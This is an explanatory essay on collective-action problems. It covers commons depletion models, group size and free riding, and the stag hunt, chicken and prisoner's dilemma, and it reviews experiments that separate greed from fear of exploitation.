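As more herders arrive, the profit on each animal falls towards zero. H. Scott Gordon had already found something similar in his 1954 model of a fishery. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) summarise his result as showing that competition under open access eliminates the whole surplus that users could have preserved by coordinating. Boats keep arriving as long as fishing is profitable, and they stop when the catch only just covers their costs. The fish may well survive this, but to see when they won't, we need a model in which this year's catch affects next year's stock.

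A standard assumption, which goes back to work Schaefer published in 1954, is that a stock grows fastest at half the maximum its environment can support. Suppose a sea can support 100 units of fish, and a stock of *X* grows by 0.4*X*(1 − *X*/100) a year. A stock of 50 then adds 10 a year, and the boats can take 10 a year indefinitely. If they take 12, only 24 units are left after ten years, and the fish run out in the fourteenth. The decline speeds up because, below 50, a smaller stock adds fewer fish each year. Slow regrowth is part of what makes this ruin possible, since with a growth rate of 0.5 instead of 0.4, the stock would rise to 60 despite the same catch of 12.

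Boats may not keep catching 12 units a year, because scarce fish are usually harder to find. Suppose a day at sea costs 300, fish sell for 100 a tonne, and a boat's daily catch in tonnes is a tenth of the stock. With a stock of 50, a boat catches 5 tonnes and makes a profit of 200. With a stock of 30, it catches 3 tonnes and breaks even, and below that it stays in port. Under open access the stock settles at about 30, where nobody makes a profit and the yearly catch is 8.4 units instead of 10. The fish are in much more danger if their price rises as they become rare, or if the last shoals are cheap to find. At 1,000 a tonne, boats would keep fishing until only 3 units were left.

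Patience matters too, because a fisher who leaves fish in the sea must wait for them to multiply. Suppose there are only two seasons, and each fish left after the first becomes *m* fish by the second, when *n* fishers divide them equally. If a fisher values a fish next season at *δ* times a fish now, he gains by leaving one only if *δm*/*n* is more than 1. When *m* is 1.5, a sole owner leaves his fish if *δ* is above two thirds. With two fishers, each gets back only 0.75 of a fish for every one he leaves, so neither leaves any, however patient he is. If the fish tripled between seasons, both fishers would leave them if *δ* were above two thirds.

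Private ownership prevents the waste in the herders' game, but even a sole owner may destroy a stock that grows slowly enough. If whales multiply by at most 5% a year and a bank pays 8% interest, an owner who cares only about money, and can kill whales cheaply, makes the most by killing them all and banking the proceeds.

Real fisheries don't have a known last season, and later models let users decide every year how much to take. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues cite several of these models. Dutta and Sundaram found in 1993 that users who choose separately can do worse than they could have done together, but they don't always deplete the resource. In Sorger's 1998 model, users deplete it when they are impatient enough. Selfish use can therefore lead to Garrett Hardin's "ruin", but selfishness and open access alone are not enough to cause it.

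### Do large groups fail more often?

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), David Hume wrote that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they own in common, because each knows the other's mind and sees that the project will collapse if he does not do his part. Hume thought a thousand people could not do it, because they would find it hard to agree on a plan and harder to carry it out, while each looked for an excuse to leave the trouble and expense to the others.

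Going from two neighbours to a thousand in Hume's example makes planning harder, but it also makes a missing worker matter less. Suppose a drained meadow is worth 50 to each of two neighbours, and each must contribute labour worth 20. If the work stops when either is absent, a neighbour who stays at home loses the 30 he would have gained, so he has no reason to free ride. But one of a thousand owners can stay at home and still expect the meadow to be drained.

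Olson gives three reasons why larger groups do worse: each member gets a smaller share of the benefit, a few members are less likely to gain enough to pay for the good themselves, and organising costs more. The first two reasons are strongest when a fixed benefit is divided among more people, as with a sea wall that prevents 300 of damage however many people own the land. But a street lamp that costs 40 and is worth 50 to one householder is still worth 50 to him if a hundred neighbours also use its light, so he would buy it in a large village as readily as in a small one.

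Olson concedes this in a footnote. He adds that such a village would still have far too few lamps, and he dismisses the case as practically unimportant because the things large groups want usually cost much more than they are worth to any one member. He is surely right about national defence. But the price of an army is enough to stop a citizen from buying one for his country, and it would stop him even in a country of a thousand people.

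A more common reply to Olson is that large groups cooperate a great deal. In the earlier Stanford entry, Russell Hardin suggests that groups may change their members' incentives, that people may have motives other than self-interest, or that they may misunderstand where their interests lie. Olson relied mainly on incentives. For example, the Sierra Club, an American environmental organisation, offers its members outdoor activities, and early unions offered cheap group insurance. Such benefits can explain why people join, but they may stop attracting members once people can get them elsewhere. When American employers began to insure their workers, they removed one reason to join a union.

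Olson's evidence that small groups perform better is suggestive at best. He cites John James, who found that in a large bank, the subgroups that took action averaged 6.5 members and those that didn't averaged 14. Subcommittees of the United States Senate averaged 5.4 members. But organisations may keep working committees small because five people can finish a discussion sooner than fourteen. Olson also cites an experiment in which groups of five boys generally did better than groups of twelve, and the same explanation might apply there.

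*Smaller Saami Herding Groups Cooperate More in a Public Goods Experiment* reports an experiment with herders in Norway that comes closer to measuring free riding. The researchers gave each herder vouchers for five litres of petrol, which he could keep or donate to a common pot. They increased the pot by half and shared it equally. The herders played once with all 30 participants from the district, then again with only their own summer herding group. The smaller herding groups cooperated more.

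The groups differed in more than size, however. A herder who gave a litre to the district pot got back 0.05 of a litre, compared with 0.3 in a herding group of five and 0.75 in a group of two. He therefore lost less by giving in a smaller group. People who herd together also know one another and may care more about what the others think of them.

An experimenter can keep a player's return on his own contribution the same in groups of different sizes by raising the multiplier in proportion to group size. *Conducting large, repeated, multi-game economic experiments using mobile platforms* describes a game with groups of 10 or 100, in which each token contributed returns 0.3 of a token to every member. A player who gives all 20 of his tokens loses 14 in either group, so a selfish player gives nothing. But if everyone gives everything, each player gets 60 tokens in the small group and 600 in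 the large one. Players in the larger group of this game therefore lose much more when everyone free rides, even though they have no stronger selfish reason to do so.

Any remaining effect of size would have to come from something other than the payoffs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, experiments confirm Hume's observation that the wish to be well thought of restrains free riding less in larger groups. Psychologists have also found that each person's output falls as groups grow, which they call the Ringelmann effect. Letting members see how well each of them performs is one way to reduce it. This suggests that people slack in large groups partly because nobody is watching, and a large group can sometimes make their work more visible.

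### Free riding outside the prisoner's dilemma

In a prisoner's dilemma, a selfish player defects no matter how many others cooperate. In some other free-rider problems, a selfish person's best choice depends on what others do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a police force that millions of people pay for. One person's money makes no difference to it, so someone may want its protection without paying. If there were no police at all, the same person might gain by joining a few neighbours in a vigilante patrol, because his help would make his own street noticeably safer. Not contributing is therefore not his dominant strategy, but the police still have a free-rider problem.

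A public good that requires a minimum total contribution can have the same effect. Suppose four players hold 20 each and can contribute all of it or none. If at least three contribute, each of the four receives 30. Otherwise the contributors lose their money and nobody receives anything.

| Other players who contribute | He contributes | He keeps his 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 20 |
| 1 | 0 | 20 |
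| 2 | 30 | 20 |
| 3 | 30 | 50 |

If exactly two others contribute, a selfish player joins them, because his money secures the good and leaves him with 30 instead of 20. If three others contribute, he keeps his money and gets 50. In one equilibrium nobody contributes, and in four others three players contribute and the fourth rides free. Each player would rather be the free rider, but if all four count on the others to contribute, each ends up with 20 instead of at least 30.

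In this game, the group can also fail to provide the good even when nobody wants a free ride. A player loses all his money if he contributes and only one other player does. If he doubts that two others will contribute, he does better to keep his 20, even if he would gladly contribute as one of three.

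## Fear of exploitation

People sometimes defect even when none of them wants a free ride. Hume's two neighbours have no reason to free ride on each other, since their meadow stays wet unless both dig. But a man who turns up alone wastes labour worth 20, so if he doubts that his neighbour will come, he has good reason to stay home.

We can distinguish fear of exploitation from free riding by asking what a person would do if he were certain that everyone else would cooperate. A free rider would still defect, because he wants the benefit without contributing, while someone who defects only from fear of exploitation would cooperate. An observer may be unable to tell them apart, since both keep their money or stay at home. But a firm promise from the others will persuade the fearful person to cooperate, while it only assures the free rider that he will have something to take advantage of.

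### Greed and fear as quantities

The psychologist Coombs (1973), in *A reparameterization of the prisoner's dilemma game*, described each player's decision as a conflict between a risk and an inducement to accept it, which he thought could sometimes be interpreted as fear and greed. Clifton (2020), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, gives the two quantities as simple differences between payoffs, following work that the sociologists Michael Macy and Andreas Flache published in 2002:

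greed = *T* − *R*

fear = *P* − *S*

Greed is what a player gains by defecting against a cooperator, and fear is what the player loses by cooperating with a defector. In Ann and Ben's prisoner's dilemma, greed is 5 − 3 = 2 and fear is 1 − 0 = 1. Kitts, Leal and colleagues (2016) point out in *Greed and Fear in Network Reciprocity* that neither is an emotion. Ann's fear is 1 even if she has never considered that Ben might defect.

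The signs of the two quantities distinguish three games. In each pair of payoffs below, Ann's comes first. The figures for chicken are Taylor's.

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Chicken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3, 3 | 5, 5 | 3, 3 |
| Only Ann cooperates | 0, 5 | 0, 4 | 2, 4 |
| Only Ben cooperates | 5, 0 | 4, 0 | 4, 2 |
| Both defect | 1, 1 | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |
| **Greed** | 2 | −1 | 1 |
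| **Fear** | 1 | 2 | −1 |

Defection is dominant only when both quantities are positive, as in the prisoner's dilemma, and Dawes's definition of a social dilemma requires this. Cooperation can still fail when only one is positive. If neither is, cooperating is better whatever the other player does, and there is no dilemma.

When cooperation fails in the prisoner's dilemma, both players defect, and neither regrets defecting given what the other did. In the stag hunt, both may defect even though each would have been happy to cooperate. In chicken, each holds out hoping the other will give way, and both end up with their worst outcome.

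### The stag hunt and the confidence it requires

The stag hunt, or assurance game, takes its name from a story told by Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Two hunters can catch a stag if both stay at their posts, but either can leave to chase hares. In the table, each hunter gets 5 if both hunt the stag. A hunter who waits for the stag alone gets nothing. A hunter who chases hares gets 4 if the other waits for the stag and 2 if both chase hares.

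There are two Nash equilibria in which the players don't leave anything to chance, one where both hunt the stag and one where both chase hares. Ann's best choice depends on how likely she thinks Ben is to cooperate. Call this probability *p*. If she cooperates, she can expect 5*p*. If she defects, she can expect 4*p* + 2(1 − *p*). More generally, cooperating gains her *R* − *T* if Ben cooperates and costs her *P* − *S* if he doesn't, so she should cooperate when

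*p*(*R* − *T*) > (1 − *p*)(*P* − *S*).

Rearranging this gives the confidence she needs:

*p* > (*P* − *S*) / ((*P* − *S*) + (*R* − *T*)) = 2 / (2 + 1) = 2/3.

If she is 60% sure that Ben will hunt the stag, she expects 3 from the stag and 3.2 from the hares, so she chases hares. She needs less confidence if a lone stag hunter loses less. For example, if she could gather berries worth 1.5 when hunting the stag alone, fear would be 0.5 and a confidence of one third would be enough. For Hume's neighbours, who gain 30 each if both dig, fear is 20 and greed is −30, so each should turn up if he is more than 40% sure the other will.

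Two thirds is also the tipping point for a large population whose members hunt in random pairs. If more than two thirds hunt stags, stag hunters do better than hare hunters, and others have reason to join them. If fewer do, stag hunters have reason to switch to hares.

Larger groups need more reliable members. Suppose ten hunters must all stay at their posts, and anyone who stays gets nothing if even one leaves. With the same payoffs, a hunter should stay only if there is at least a two-thirds chance that all nine others will. If each of the nine is 95% reliable, independently of the rest, that chance is only 63%, so a sensible hunter leaves. With five hunters it would be 81%, and he would stay. A large group can therefore fail where a small one succeeds, even though nobody is tempted to free ride.

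### Risk dominance and doubts about doubts

Both hunters prefer the stag, but chasing hares is safer. The game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten called this kind of safety *risk dominance*. In a symmetric game with two players and two choices, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one whose choice does better against a partner who is equally likely to make either choice. Against such a partner, hunting the stag yields 2.5 on average and chasing hares yields 3, so mutual defection is risk-dominant. This is true whenever fear is greater than *R* − *T*, or equivalently, whenever a hunter needs to be more than 50% confident that the other will cooperate in order to cooperate.

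This weakens Taylor's argument that rational players will settle on the equilibrium they all like best. He assumes that each will expect the others to aim for it. In the assurance game he uses as an example, *R* is 4, *T* is 2, *P* is 3 and *S* is 1, so a player does better by cooperating if he is more than 50% confident that the other will cooperate, and neither equilibrium is safer. But with the hunters' payoffs, a player who had no idea what his partner would do should chase hares, and so should anyone who thinks his partner may have no idea.

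Ann has reason to worry about Ben even though he would lose 1 by leaving her at her post, because he may still defect out of fear of what she will do. *Nothing to Fear but Fear Itself* (2005), an article on differences between men and women in social dilemmas, suggests that fear was in effect absent from an earlier experiment because the experimenter had removed greed from both players' payoffs, so neither could gain by exploiting the other. The article instead proposes a lopsided game in which one player has reason to fear the other's greed. Its point about the earlier experiment is fair if the players understand each other's payoffs and trust each other's judgement.

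Suppose Ann wants to hunt the stag and knows that Ben does too, but she thinks there is a 40% chance that he distrusts her and will chase hares. She is then at most 60% sure that he will hunt the stag, so she chases hares herself. If Ben thinks there is a 40% chance that she doubts him in this way, he will chase hares too, even though he knows that she wants to hunt the stag.

Even a small uncertainty can have this effect, as the economist Ariel Rubinstein showed in 1989 with a puzzle about email. In a version with two hunters, Ann and Ben, stags are out on half of all mornings, and only Ann can see them from her hill. When she sees one, she sends Ben a messenger. He sends one back to confirm, she sends another to confirm that his arrived, and so on until a messenger gets lost. Each messenger has a one in ten chance of getting lost.

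If no messenger reaches Ben, there is probably no stag, so he chases hares. If Ann sees a stag but gets no reply, either her messenger got lost, which has a probability of 10%, or he arrived and Ben's got lost, which has a probability of 9%. Ben is therefore slightly more likely than not to have heard nothing and to be chasing hares. Ann can be at most 47% sure that he will hunt the stag, so she chases hares too. If Ben has heard from Ann but his reply goes unanswered, the odds are again 10 to 9 that she never got it and is chasing hares. The same reasoning applies however many messengers get through. Even after twenty safe deliveries, when both know that there is a stag and that the other knows it, fully rational hunters still chase hares.

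Real hunters would probably set out after two or three messages, because few people reason through twenty steps or expect anyone else to. The puzzle also depends on risk dominance. If cooperation required only one-third confidence, Ann could set out whenever she saw a stag and Ben whenever he heard from her, and neither would have a reason to act differently.

### Chicken

In chicken, a player who expects the other to defect does better by cooperating. The two landowners in Olson's "privileged" group are an example. Their sea wall costs 100 and saves each of them 150. If they share the cost equally, each gains 100. If one pays for everything, he gains 50 and the other gains 150. If neither pays, neither gains anything. Greed is therefore 150 − 100 = 50, and fear is 0 − 50 = −50.

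Olson presumed that such a group would get its wall. Taylor objects that this is safe to presume only if exactly one person is willing to pay for the whole wall. When there are two, each may wait for the other. If both are unsure what the other will do, there is an equilibrium in which each pays with a probability of one half, so a quarter of the time nobody builds the wall.

Each owner would like to convince the other that he will never pay. Clifton gives the classic example of Chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other. A driver can win by throwing out his steering wheel, but only if the other driver sees it in time, and if both do it they crash. A player in Chicken therefore benefits from a reputation for stubbornness, whereas a player in a stag hunt wants the other to know that he will cooperate.

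### Does fear matter when defection is dominant?

In a prisoner's dilemma, Ann should defect even if she is certain that Ben will cooperate. If she plays only once and the payoffs include everything she cares about, the size of her fear doesn't affect her choice. She defects whether *S*, her payoff from cooperating while Ben defects, is 0 or −100.

Removing fear altogether would not help much. Suppose an outsider raises a lone cooperator's payoff from 0 to 2. Fear is now −1 and greed is still 2, so the prisoner's dilemma has become a game of chicken. Ann will cooperate if she expects Ben to defect, but she will exploit him if she expects him to cooperate. Lowering *T* from 5 to 2 instead would help more, because greed becomes −1, the game becomes a stag hunt, and mutual cooperation is an equilibrium.

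Conscience can lower *T* in this way. Suppose Ann dislikes taking advantage of a cooperator as much as she would dislike losing 3. She is now a *conditional cooperator*, someone who cooperates if enough others do or if she expects them to. How sure of Ben she needs to be depends on the size of her fear. If her fear is 1, as before, she needs to be more than 50% sure that Ben will cooperate. If *S* were −2 instead of 0, her fear would be 3 and she would need to be more than 75% sure. If she were 60% sure, she would cooperate in the first case and defect in the second, although the money payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma in both. If her conscience were weaker, and she disliked exploiting him only as much as losing 1, *T* would be 4 and she would defect however much she trusted him.

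Fear also matters if the players meet again. Suppose Ann and Ben will play their prisoner's dilemma five times, and each must choose in advance either to always defect or to cooperate at first and then copy the other's last move. If both choose to copy, each earns 15. If both always defect, each earns 5. If only one copies, the copier earns 4 and the defector earns 9. Over the whole series, greed is 9 − 15 = −6 and fear is 5 − 4 = 1, so they are in a stag hunt, and each should copy if they think the chance that the other will copy is above one in seven. Allowing other plans complicates this, since a player might copy for four rounds and defect in the last.

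Finally, people can misjudge each other's payoffs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a "common knowledge" prisoner's dilemma, in which one player has no greed but defects because he knows that the other will. Suppose Ann has her usual payoffs and Ben has those of the stag hunt. Her dominant strategy is to defect, so Ben defects too. She gets 1 and he gets 2, instead of the 3 and 5 they would get by cooperating. Ben is right to be afraid here. But if both had stag-hunt payoffs and each thought it 40% likely that the other had Ann's, both would defect for fear that the other was greedy, though neither was.

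Some evidence suggests that the sizes of greed and fear affect what people do even in a game played once for money. Ahn, Ostrom and colleagues (2001), in *Cooperation in PD Games*, ran four such prisoner's dilemmas and found that both quantities, suitably scaled, helped to predict choices. Players who had earlier reached the best equilibrium in coordination games were also more likely to cooperate. Those earlier games would not matter to someone who cared only about the money and understood that defection was dominant. Their effect makes sense if many players were conditional cooperators who had learned to expect others to cooperate.

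Fear can matter even among agents who don't think about their partners. Kitts and colleagues simulated agents on a grid, each playing prisoner's dilemmas with its eight neighbours and then copying whichever neighbour had earned the most. Greed and fear affected the spread of cooperation quite differently. In some conditions, temporarily reducing fear raised cooperation permanently, because cooperation spread to agents who kept cooperating afterwards.

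### Are commons stag hunts?

The economist Amartya Sen named the assurance problem in the 1960s, in work on how much people save for future generations. In an assurance problem, people would save if they were sure that others would, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma they would rather not save whatever others did. The agricultural economist Runge (1981) argued in *Common Property Externalities* that the tragedy of the commons in grazing is an assurance problem, not a prisoner's dilemma. If so, herders overgraze because they are uncertain what their neighbours will do, and they can solve the problem with private property or other rules that make their behaviour predictable.

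Runge (1984), in *The Causes and Consequences of the Commons Dilemma in Natural Resource Economics*, argues that if defection is each person's best choice whatever others do, nobody needs to think about what others will do. People who share a pasture do think about it, because each one's grazing affects what the others' cattle can eat. In Runge's model, based on work by the economist Partha Dasgupta, identical users each choose how much to produce, and everyone's output harms everyone else. Each user's best level of output depends on how much the others produce. Runge concludes that the game is not a prisoner's dilemma, and that users who are assured of each other's restraint need not overproduce.

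The model has no dominant strategy, but that does not make it a stag hunt. At the level of output that is best for the group, one more unit brings its producer as much as it costs all the users together, and he bears only his share of that cost. He therefore gains by producing more, even if he is sure that the others will hold back. The model's only non-cooperative equilibrium is overuse, whereas a stag hunt also has one in which everybody cooperates.

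The five herders whose animals are worth 120 − *G* each are in much the same position. If one goes up from 12 animals to 20 while the others keep 12, he earns 1,040 instead of 720, so greed is 320. If he cuts back from 20 to 12 while the others keep 20, he earns 336 instead of 400, so fear is only 64. Assurance that the others will hold back makes matters worse, because the fewer animals his neighbours keep, the more it pays a herder to keep. Taylor similarly notes that Hardin's herdsmen would profit even more from adding animals if the others held back. Faysse (2005), a review of game models of the commons, likewise calls free riding the fundamental problem of common-pool resources.

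Runge's reading works better for commons that already have rules. According to Taylor, villages with open fields allotted each member a "stint", a fixed number of animals, and punished those who exceeded it. The punishments suggest that some villagers were tempted to cheat, but they could also reassure the rest. Suppose the five herders agree on 12 animals each and a fine of 400 for keeping 20, which neighbours collect only if they have obeyed the rule themselves. The fine reduces a lone rule-breaker's earnings from 1,040 to 640, less than the 720 he would get by obeying. If all five break the rule, nobody pays the fine and each still earns 400. Greed is now −80 and fear is still 64, so the fine has turned their problem into a stag hunt. If the other four will either all obey or all cheat, a herder should obey when he is more than 44% sure that they will obey.

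Some shared-resource problems, such as Hume's meadow, are stag hunts even without fines. Assurance that others will cooperate is unlikely to be enough alone where a little restraint does a little good whatever the others do, as on most overgrazed pastures.

### Why the linear game cannot separate the motives

In the four-player public-goods game, contributing leaves a player 12 worse off no matter how many others contribute. Greed is therefore 44 − 32 = 12 when the other three contribute, and fear is 20 − 8 = 12 when none of them does.

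Greed and fear are equal in every linear public-goods game, because the return on a player's own contribution never depends on what others give. Raising the multiplier from 1.6 to 2 lowers both to 10. They are also equal in Hardin's pasture when each extra animal does a fixed amount of damage. If that damage is 3 and ten herders share it, both are 0.7.

A player who keeps his money in this game may therefore want a free ride or fear being the only one to give, and his choice alone does not show which. Anatol Rapoport's K-index, a common measure of how favourable a prisoner's dilemma is to cooperation, does not distinguish the two motives either. It divides *R* − *P* by *T* − *S*, which gives 0.4 for Ann and Ben. If *T* were 4 and *S* were −1, greed would fall from 2 to 1 and fear would rise from 1 to 2, but the index would still be 0.4. To separate the motives, an experimenter has to change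 one quantity while holding the other fixed, for instance by refunding contributors when too few others contribute.

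## Which obstacle matters more in experiments

Researchers can test whether free riding or fear of exploitation does more harm by removing one of them and seeing if more people cooperate. Dawes, Orbell and colleagues (1986), in *Organizing Groups for Collective Action*, did this with a group project that would fail if too few people contributed. In one version, they offered a money-back guarantee, which returned contributions if the project failed. In another, called "fair share", everyone had to pay if the project succeeded.

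### Refunds and enforced contributions

We can see what each rule does by applying it to the earlier game, in which four players hold 20 each and all four receive 30 if at least three contribute. The first number in each cell is what a player ends up with if he contributes, and the second is what he ends up with if he doesn't volunteer.

| Other players who contribute | Ordinary rules | Money-back guarantee | Fair share |
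|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 20 | 20, 20 | 0, 20 |
| 1 | 0, 20 | 20, 20 | 0, 20 |
| 2 | 30, 20 | 30, 20 | 30, 20 |
| 3 | 30, 50 | 30, 50 | 30, 30 |

With the guarantee, a contributor can't lose his money on a failed project, so he has nothing to fear. But he can still end up with 50 by leaving the other three to pay. Fair share removes that temptation, because he has to pay his 20 anyway if the other three contribute. It doesn't remove the fear, since he still loses his 20 if he contributes and the project fails.

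Dawes and colleagues ran the experiment three times. The money-back guarantee did no better than the ordinary rules, while fair share increased contributions significantly. This suggests that free riding was the bigger obstacle.

The researchers had expected fair share to do better because confidence that others would contribute wouldn't discourage people from contributing themselves. Suppose a selfish player thinks that each of the other three will contribute with the same probability, independently of the others. With the guarantee, he does better by contributing only if that probability is below 60%, so if the guarantee makes people confident that others will pay, it gives them a reason not to. Under fair share, he does better by contributing if the probability is above about 70%, so confidence makes him more willing to pay. Participants' expectations of each other gave some support to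 this explanation of why the guarantee failed, though Dawes and colleagues thought that participants' motives must have played a part too.

The fair share result is harder to interpret because the rule changes more than a player's own temptation to free ride. Under ordinary rules, three contributors end up with 30 each while the fourth player has 50. Someone who would happily pay if everybody did might refuse to pay for the fourth player's free ride. The guarantee doesn't remove this concern, because it applies only when the project fails, but fair share does, because it makes the fourth player pay. Some of the people who contributed because of fair share may therefore have had no wish to free ride and only wanted to avoid being taken advantage of.

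Rapoport and Eshed-Levy (1989), in *Provision of step-level public goods*, had 12 groups of five people play three versions of a similar game, in which three of the five had to contribute. One version had both obstacles, one had only greed and one had only fear. Greed and fear both reduced contributions, but greed reduced them more. Psychologists also cite Poppe and Utens (1986) and Yamagishi and Sato (1986) as evidence that greed matters more. Rapoport and Eshed-Levy used "fear" narrowly, to mean the wish not to waste one's money, while other researchers use it to mean reluctance to contribute when others may not be contributing (Kurzban et al., 2001).

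Refunds did better in other experiments. According to List and Lucking-Riley (2002), Bagnoli and McKee found in 1991 that groups with a refund rule provided a public good efficiently. But all of Bagnoli and McKee's experiments used refunds, so they can't show how the same groups would have done without refunds.

Some groups also fail because their members don't know whether their money is needed. Erev and Rapoport studied this in 1990 with groups of five that needed three contributors to get a public good. When everyone chose at once, 43% of people contributed but only 14% of the groups got the good. When people chose in turn and could see the earlier choices, 45% contributed and 67% of the groups got it. Seeing the earlier choices hardly changed how many people gave, but they wasted much less money.

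### Changing the payoffs

In a two-person prisoner's dilemma, an experimenter can increase greed by raising *T* or increase fear by lowering *S*, without changing the payoffs for mutual cooperation or mutual defection. Ahn and colleagues did this in their four games and found that greed had the larger effect, according to a review of earlier work in *The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma* (Gächter, Lee and colleagues, 2024). However, the players learned the result of each game before playing the next, which also affected their choices. In a draft paper, *Redistributive Inequality in Cooperation Dilemmas*, Mantilla (2012) varied greed and fear across three games and found that fear reduced cooperation considerably more than greed did.

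Mengel (2018), in *Risk and Temptation*, combined 96 studies with more than 3,500 participants to test whether risk or temptation matters more. Her index of risk is (*P* − *S*)/*P*, the fraction of the mutual-defection payoff that a player loses by cooperating with a defector. Her index of temptation is (*T* − *R*)/*T*, the fraction of the highest payoff that a player gives up by cooperating with a cooperator. Risk best explained the differences in cooperation between games played once, and temptation best explained those between games repeated a known number of times.

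Gächter and colleagues reanalysed the 73 games in Mengel's data that people had played once or with changing partners. Across all 73, cooperation was 2.6 percentage points lower for each 0.1 increase in the risk index. But some of these games were not prisoner's dilemmas. Two were games of chicken, for example, and in others *P* equalled *S*, so there was no fear. In some of the rest, players could have earned at least as much by taking turns exploiting each other as by cooperating. When the researchers left out all of these, 36 games remained, and the difference shrank to 0.5 points. That estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as Mengel's, so the reanalysis weakens her conclusion about one-shot games without refuting it.

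They also ran new experiments with eight prisoner's dilemmas. In every game, each player got 500 units if both cooperated. The researchers varied the other payoffs and told nobody the results until the end. They recruited 162 students at the University of Nottingham and 160 online workers to play all eight games, with one chosen at random for payment. The students earned £4.79 on average and the workers $5.00. Another 1,609 online workers played just one game each, for an average of $3.13. The last three columns of the table show how many people cooperated.

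| *T*, *P*, *S* | Greed | Fear | Gain from mutual cooperation (*R* − *P*) | Students | Workers, eight games | Workers, one game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600, 200, 90 | 100 | 110 | 300 | 49% | 59% | 61% |
| 600, 200, 20 | 100 | 180 | 300 | 45% | 60% | 64% |
| 800, 200, 90 | 300 | 110 | 300 | 36% | 47% | 59% |
| 800, 200, 20 | 300 | 180 | 300 | 38% | 40% | 53% |
| 600, 400, 180 | 100 | 220 | 100 | 38% | 50% | 47% |
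| 600, 400, 40 | 100 | 360 | 100 | 33% | 48% | 50% |
| 800, 400, 180 | 300 | 220 | 100 | 28% | 45% | 56% |
| 800, 400, 40 | 300 | 360 | 100 | 28% | 42% | 53% |

Raising *T* from 600 to 800 reduced cooperation by about 9 percentage points among the students and 11 among the workers who played all eight games. It made no difference on average among workers who played only one. People may notice a higher temptation only when they can compare it with a lower one, or they may think the experimenter wants them to react to it. Lowering *S* had no significant effect in any of the three groups. Cooperation was higher in all three when mutual cooperation was better than mutual defection by 300 rather than 100. The difference was about 10 points among the students, 5 among the workers who played eight games and 8 among those who played one.

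The experiment was a weaker test of fear than of greed. It changed greed by 200 units, but lowering *S* increased fear by only 70 or 140. Fear also doubled when the researchers raised *P* from 200 to 400, because they adjusted *S* to keep Mengel's risk index constant. Some of the effect they attribute to a smaller gain from cooperation could therefore be due to fear.

The second and fifth games in the table help separate the two. Greed is 100 in both, and fear is similar, at 180 and 220, but the gain from mutual cooperation is 300 in one and 100 in the other. Cooperation was 7 to 17 points lower in the game with the smaller gain. Fear differs by a larger amount, 70, between the first and second games, but this had no consistent effect on cooperation. These comparisons support the researchers' interpretation, at least when greed is low. In the corresponding pair of games with *T* at 800, cooperation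 was 10 points lower among the students but slightly higher among the workers.

Averages may also hide differences between people. Mengel found that women cooperated more than the average man when risk was low and less when it was high, with no difference overall. The experiments in *Nothing to Fear but Fear Itself* also supported the idea that fear leads women to defect when the game includes a real risk of exploitation. Men and women expected different things from their partners, which partly explained this result.

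Mengel concludes that policymakers will probably achieve more by reducing the risk of cooperating, for instance with information campaigns or direct transfers, than by reducing temptation. The eight games give little reason to expect much from transfers that only reduce a lone cooperator's loss. Information campaigns are more promising because they can change what people expect others to do, and those expectations mattered a great deal.

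### Conditional cooperation

Gächter and colleagues asked participants how likely they thought the other player was to cooperate. Students whose estimates were 10 percentage points higher were about 6 points more likely to cooperate themselves, after allowing for differences in the payoffs. So doubts about whether others will cooperate can prevent cooperation even if the size of a lone cooperator's loss has little effect.

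This link doesn't prove that expectations cause cooperation, because people who have decided to defect may then tell themselves that everybody else will too. Dawes, McTavish and Shaklee made a similar argument in 1977, after finding that players' predictions varied more than those of observers who had no choice to make.

Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr avoided the problem in 2001 with a version of the strategy method. Groups of four played a public-goods game with 20 tokens each. Each person first chose a contribution in the usual way, then filled in a table with how much they would give for each whole-number average contribution by the other three, from 0 to 20. The experimenters used the ordinary contributions of three members and set the fourth member's contribution from that person's table. Nobody knew in advance whose table would count, so everyone had reason to take both decisions seriously.

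The table shows what a person would give if he were certain of the others' contributions, so it separates free riders from people who hold back only out of fear. About a third of the participants gave nothing, no matter how much the others gave. About half were conditional cooperators, who gave more when the others gave more, though many gave somewhat less than the others' average.

If these proportions are typical, both obstacles matter, but they affect different people, and assurance would persuade only the conditional cooperators. A group may also include enough free riders to make the conditional cooperators' doubts reasonable.

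Not all the evidence supports conditional cooperation. Ashley, Ball and Eckel reanalysed two classic public-goods experiments, allowing for different responses to giving more than others and giving less. They found little sign that people were matching each other's contributions, and more sign that they disliked unequal outcomes. The two motives are hard to tell apart in these games because someone who gives more than the others also ends up with less money.

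### How contributions decline

When the same people play a public-goods game for several rounds, they often contribute less over time. Kurzban et al. suggest that players who find they gave more than average cut back, while the rest give the same as before. They say contributions must then spiral down to zero, but that doesn't quite follow. If four players give 20, 16, 12 and 8, and those who cut back never go below the average, contributions will fall towards 8 and stay there. They reach zero only if someone gives nothing or if people cut back to below the average.

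Even a slight tendency to give less than the average is enough to make contributions fall. Suppose four players each get 20 tokens per round and give an average of 12 in the first round. In each later round, every player gives 90% of the previous round's average.

| Round | Average contribution |
|---|---|
| 1 | 12.0 |
| 2 | 10.8 |
| 3 | 9.7 |
| 4 | 8.7 |
| 5 | 7.9 |
| 10 | 4.6 |

None of these players is a pure free rider, since each would give 18 tokens if the last average had been 20. But because each gives slightly less than the last average, contributions fall by more than half over ten rounds. If the players matched the average exactly, contributions would stay at 12.

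A single free rider does more damage. Suppose three players each match the average of what the other three members gave in the previous round, and the fourth always gives nothing. If the three start by giving 12, each sees two contributions of 12 and one of 0, so each gives 8 in the second round. By the fifth round they are giving 2.4. An observer who saw just the later rounds might think all four were selfish.

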